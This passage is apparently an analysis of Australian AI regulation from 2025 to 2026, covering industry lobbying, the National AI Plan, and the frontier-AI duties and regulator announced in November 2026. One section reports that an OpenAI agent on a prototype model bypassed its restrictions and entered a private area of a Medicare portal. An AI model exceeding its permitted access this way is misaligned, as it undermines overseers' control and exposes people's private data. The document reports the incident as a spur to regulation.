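Ai Group took a tougher line in 2025 than it had in its submission. In August, Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's adviser on the labour market, published a study of generative AI. Its first four recommendations proposed that the government lead the country's transition to AI. Ai Group rejected these recommendations in a joint statement with the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the Business Council of Australia and the Council of Small Business Organisations of Australia. The four groups wrote that there was "no evidence" to support this role for government "or for more regulation". They also objected to designing the introduction of AI jointly with workers, which they compared to union demands for a veto. They supported the other six recommendations, which dealt with skills.

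Ai Group did not explain what had changed since its submission.

The Australian Industry Group also welcomed the Productivity Commission's interim report. In a statement, Willox praised the report's conclusion that governments should "regulate the behaviours, not the technology", and added that a business may not misrepresent its products "whether you're using a fax machine or AI tools". The ban on misrepresentation does apply whatever the technology, but it does not require anyone to test hiring software before an employer uses it.

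Ai Group's shift may have been tactical. In 2024 the department had asked how to make the guardrails mandatory, and a lobby group that expects new rules has reason to bargain over the details. Once ministers began to hesitate, Ai Group could ask for no new rules. It had already taken that position for workplaces in June 2024, so in 2025 it was partly extending an existing view to the rest of the economy.

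Ai Group's statements in 2025 probably mattered more than its submission. They came while the government was reconsidering, they supported the course it eventually took, and three other national business groups backed one of them. No one can separate Ai Group's share of that pressure from everyone else's.

### The Senate committee's advice

The government also had advice in favour of an AI Act. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended new economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI, in line with Option 3, in its final report in November 2024.

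The government did not reply until 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) groups the committee's recommendations by theme and does not explicitly accept or reject the proposal for an Act. Under safety and regulation, the government agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", then repeated the Plan's commitment to existing laws. It listed work on privacy, online safety, copyright and medical devices, and confirmed that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". It gave no reason for preferring this approach to the committee's proposal.

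The committee's report makes it harder to attribute the retreat to the 2024 debate as a whole. By the end of that year, the parliamentary committee had recommended an Act, some businesses and consumer groups supported one, and several regulators favoured a framework law. Almost all of this advice would have led to some form of mandatory guardrails.

### The critics and the government's answer

In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision "a major reversal". The campaign group Digital Rights Watch, in its *Media Release* (2025), welcomed the Plan's support for privacy reform and workers' participation, but described these as aspirations rather than firm commitments. It wanted a separate AI law and accused the government of giving in to "Big Tech". The Greens senator David Shoebridge, quoted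 in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*, dismissed the government's confidence in existing laws as "glib assurances".

The government answered that those laws already applied to AI and that it would keep reviewing them. It pointed to action on particular harms, including a change to the criminal law on sexually explicit deepfakes and possible restrictions on "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images. Such targeted laws can be quicker to pass than a general Act, and they avoid imposing paperwork on firms that cause no harm.

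They also leave out much of what the guardrails were meant to provide, notably duties on developers and checks before release. The Treasury review offered some reassurance about consumer law, but the government did not explain in the Plan how existing laws would fill those gaps.

The government still left room for more regulation, writing in the Plan that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required it. In 2026 it announced mandatory rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

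## Has the retreat lasted?

The retreat has lasted only in part. In 2026 the government announced a return to mandatory rules for AI, but they would cover far fewer companies than the guardrails would have. Companies that build the most advanced models are to face a new law and a new regulator, while firms that sell or use ordinary hiring software would, for now, be subject only to existing laws.

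### The July speech

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the change of direction on 15 July 2026, seven months after the National AI Plan. The news site Capital Brief reported that he promised a "clear, consistent, and mandatory" national standard for AI. But he added that the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, because that could cost Australia investment. A new Office of AI in his department would coordinate the work.

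The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients to expect a bill in early 2027 and described the speech as a shift from the Plan's preference for voluntary guidance and targeted amendments. The *Australian AI Update* from White & Case, another law firm, called it a reversal.

At that stage the standards were mostly about data centres. Operators of large ones would have to pay for new electricity supplies and limit their water use. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, the industry minister, Ayres, said several times that the legislation concerned large data centres. Karvelas asked him whether Ed Husic had been right about guardrails, since the government now seemed to be taking the same approach. Ayres listed what the government had done since 2025 without answering yes or no.

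It was also unclear how broad the new framework would be. According to *From Principles to Power Points*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, the Office of AI was supposed to replace a sector-by-sector approach with a single national framework. But in August, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the same firm, wrote in *From patchwork to playbook* that a single framework regulating AI across the economy was no longer being considered. They noted that Albanese had not said who would have to follow the standards.

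On 20 July the government published five further priorities for consumer safety. It planned to reform privacy law and legislate a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design their products for safety. It also planned to work on AI safety in workplaces, consider changes to consumer law and develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The program looked rather like Option 1 without the ten guardrails, because different ministers were to lead different parts of it.

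### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June, four weeks before the speech, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself. This one was researching public spending on medical care, according to a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It ran on a prototype model still in training. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the model bypassed its restrictions and entered a section holding private files.

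OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Albanese later called the direct effects minor. He was angrier about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. The company learned of it in August but did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response.

The incident exposed a problem with relying on existing laws. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Criminal liability often depends on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI said the breach was unintentional. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". About six months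 before the agent entered the portal, the government had called existing laws strong and largely technology-neutral, and Ai Group had agreed.

In September the government commissioned a rapid review from the prime minister's department and several other agencies. It released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. It kept the full report secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

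Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the wording of recommendation 3 is weaker. As reproduced in Bot Mutiny's blog post on the review, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The difference matters less because the government separately promised to make reporting compulsory. Recommendation 4 was to look at protections for AI developers and others who promptly disclose incidents and near misses, so that fear of the consequences would not deter them.

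### The duties announced in November

Also on 10 November, Albanese said that the AI Standards legislation would impose safety and security duties on all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The government uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models of the day, ABC News reported. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, reported, these companies would have to:

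- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce serious risks from their models
- notify the government of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the government updates the standards

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties", although the government has not given amounts. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The government had said in April that the institute would not be a regulator. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

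OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known companies likely to be covered by the legislation, did not publicly oppose it. In October they had told Parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary. After the announcement, OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation.

Others doubted that the regulator would be effective. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people able to test frontier models. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She argued that this required attracting the computing power used to train models, and that Australia's copyright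 licensing rules were the main obstacle.

The government is also considering a criminal offence. Recommendation 8 of the rapid review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions without having to show that anyone intended the model's conduct. The review also suggested criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new regulatory duties. Both are options for officials to study, and neither is yet government policy.

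Legal academics disagreed about how useful such an offence would be. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University saw a role for criminal liability but expected that it would be hard to prove fault and to show that a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thought civil penalties would be "much more useful". He compared the idea with workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct attracts a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can be a crime. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted criminal liability for the people in charge, because the companies were so rich that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough".

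### How the new rules compare with the 2024 options

The plan is closest in form to Option 3, the AI Act that Ai Group never mentioned. It would put AI-specific duties into new legislation, apply them directly to developers and create a regulator to enforce them. But its coverage is far narrower than that of any of the three options.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
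| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI and general-purpose models, whatever their size | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Outside checks | Assessment by the developer, an outside assessor or a government body before deployment | Independent evaluation of models |
| Incidents | Deployer tells the developer | Company tells the government |
| Published documents | Governance policies and accountability processes | Safety and security frameworks |
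| People affected by AI decisions | Notice that AI is involved, and a way to complain | No equivalent |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators, joined by an AI regulator under Option 3 | A new AI safety regulator |

The new duties are stricter because a developer could no longer rely on checking its own model, as it might have under the 2024 guardrails, and would have to report incidents to the government. The reporting duty fits the Medicare case better than the guardrails did. OpenAI was both developer and user of the agent, so requiring deployers to tell developers about incidents would have achieved nothing. The guardrails also relied heavily on checks before a system went on the market, and this model was still in training. They might have required OpenAI to look for dangerous capabilities, but they would probably not have required it to report the incident to the government.

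For most other uses of AI, the new rules would do much less. The hypothetical manufacturer that buys a tool to screen job applicants would have no new duties, and neither would the tool's supplier unless it was a frontier company. Nobody would have to tell applicants that software had rejected them. If the supplier had built the tool on a frontier model, the model's maker would have to manage serious risks, but an evaluation of the model would be unlikely to reveal whether the finished tool marked down older applicants.

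The scope of the rules could still change. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* described them as applying to companies "developing and operating" frontier models. That presumably excludes a business that only subscribes to one, but the bill will have to make this clear. In 2024 the department suggested a computing-power threshold for general-purpose models. The government has not announced a threshold for frontier models, and a definition tied to current capability would need regular updating.

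Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP in Australia and New Zealand, welcomed the announcement but complained that frontier models had "consumed most of the oxygen". She argued that most organisations would use AI through business software, where the framework would have its greatest practical effect. She is probably right about how organisations will use AI, but the duties announced so far do not apply to ordinary business software.

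### Which of Ai Group's objections still apply?

The concern about cost to small firms mostly doesn't apply to the new plan, which would put the compliance work on frontier companies. Few if any Australian SMEs could afford to train a frontier model. Small firms might be affected indirectly if developers raised their prices or released models later in Australia. They might also benefit from published safety frameworks and from independent tests they couldn't run themselves.

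The objection could also apply to the other reforms. A digital duty of care or a stronger privacy law might apply to small developers and to businesses that use AI, depending on how Parliament drafts it. If so, Ai Group's requests for templates, phased introduction and lighter paperwork would be relevant again.

Ai Group's concern about trade secrets now applies mainly to large companies, which will have to let outsiders evaluate their models. Its argument for aligning with other countries' rules has some force against the proposed criminal offence, which Dynamic Business described as the first of its kind in the world. Its complaint that risk is treated as binary arguably applies more strongly than before, because a company will be either inside the frontier category or outside it. That category depends on how advanced a model is, so a simple system that makes important decisions about people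 would fall outside it.

In the Australian Industry Group's response to the July plans, its chief executive, Innes Willox, called it "sensible" to coordinate AI policy in the prime minister's department. He asked the government to say whether it would use a "heavy or hidden hand" in regulating employers, providers and investors. He warned that over-regulation would reduce Australia's competitiveness and productivity when the country was already slow to adopt AI. He also wanted quick decisions on data centres, saying investors would go elsewhere if they did not feel welcome.

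The statement did not oppose mandatory standards, identify any rule that would go too far, or repeat Willox's December 2025 claim that existing laws were robust enough. Much of it was about investment and skills, which made sense while the standards were mainly about data centres. Ai Group has made no known response to the November announcement, so it is unclear whether it regards duties on frontier companies as over-regulation. Most of its members would be customers of those companies and have reason to want the models tested.

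### Workplaces, unions and the parliamentary committee

The announced duties still do not cover AI at work, the area where Ai Group most wanted special treatment. In July Ayres called the industrial relations framework "absolutely robust" and said other ministers would continue to handle workplace questions with employers and unions. The Attorney-General's Department listed AI safety at work among the July priorities, to be pursued through a forum of government, employers and unions. This is close to the separate approach Ai Group requested in 2024, but it could still lead to new obligations for employers.

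The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, welcomed the November announcement in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. The ACTU said the Medicare breach had shown that AI companies could not regulate themselves, and that Australia should not let them train frontier models in the country until protections were in place. It also pointed to Qantas, which had announced 850 job cuts that day while speeding up its use of AI, although none of the six duties would prevent such cuts.

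The ACTU had asked for more a few days earlier. Its secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told a parliamentary committee that the law gave workers too little protection against redundancy, monitoring and AI training that used their work without proper consent. Sugue (2026) reported in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* that Donnelly wanted a regulator with power to oversee AI in workplaces. As an example of secrecy, Donnelly cited 2,500 job cuts at National Australia Bank, which would not tell the union whether AI was involved. The bank's chief executive later denied that the cuts were connected to AI. The case is better evidence for a duty to explain such decisions than for the claim that AI caused the losses.

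The committee was the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both houses of Parliament had set up on 20 August. The opposition proposed it and the government agreed. Its final report, in late November, made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported an AI safety regulator and wanted another parliamentary committee to monitor AI permanently. It also recommended payment for creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that did not comply.

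The committee heard that staff often felt management had imposed AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation before employers introduce AI tools. This recommendation is weaker than the enforceable rights the ACTU sought, and it adds little to the National AI Plan, which already supported consultation.

The committee found that SMEs wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity. In Recommendation 44, it asked the government to work with unions and industry to help organisations and their workers benefit from AI, "especially for Small and Medium Enterprises". It also recommended programs and awareness campaigns to show businesses what AI could do for them. These proposals address poor understanding of AI's opportunities, the obstacle firms named most often in Ai Group's early 2024 survey. The government has not yet decided which proposals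 to adopt.
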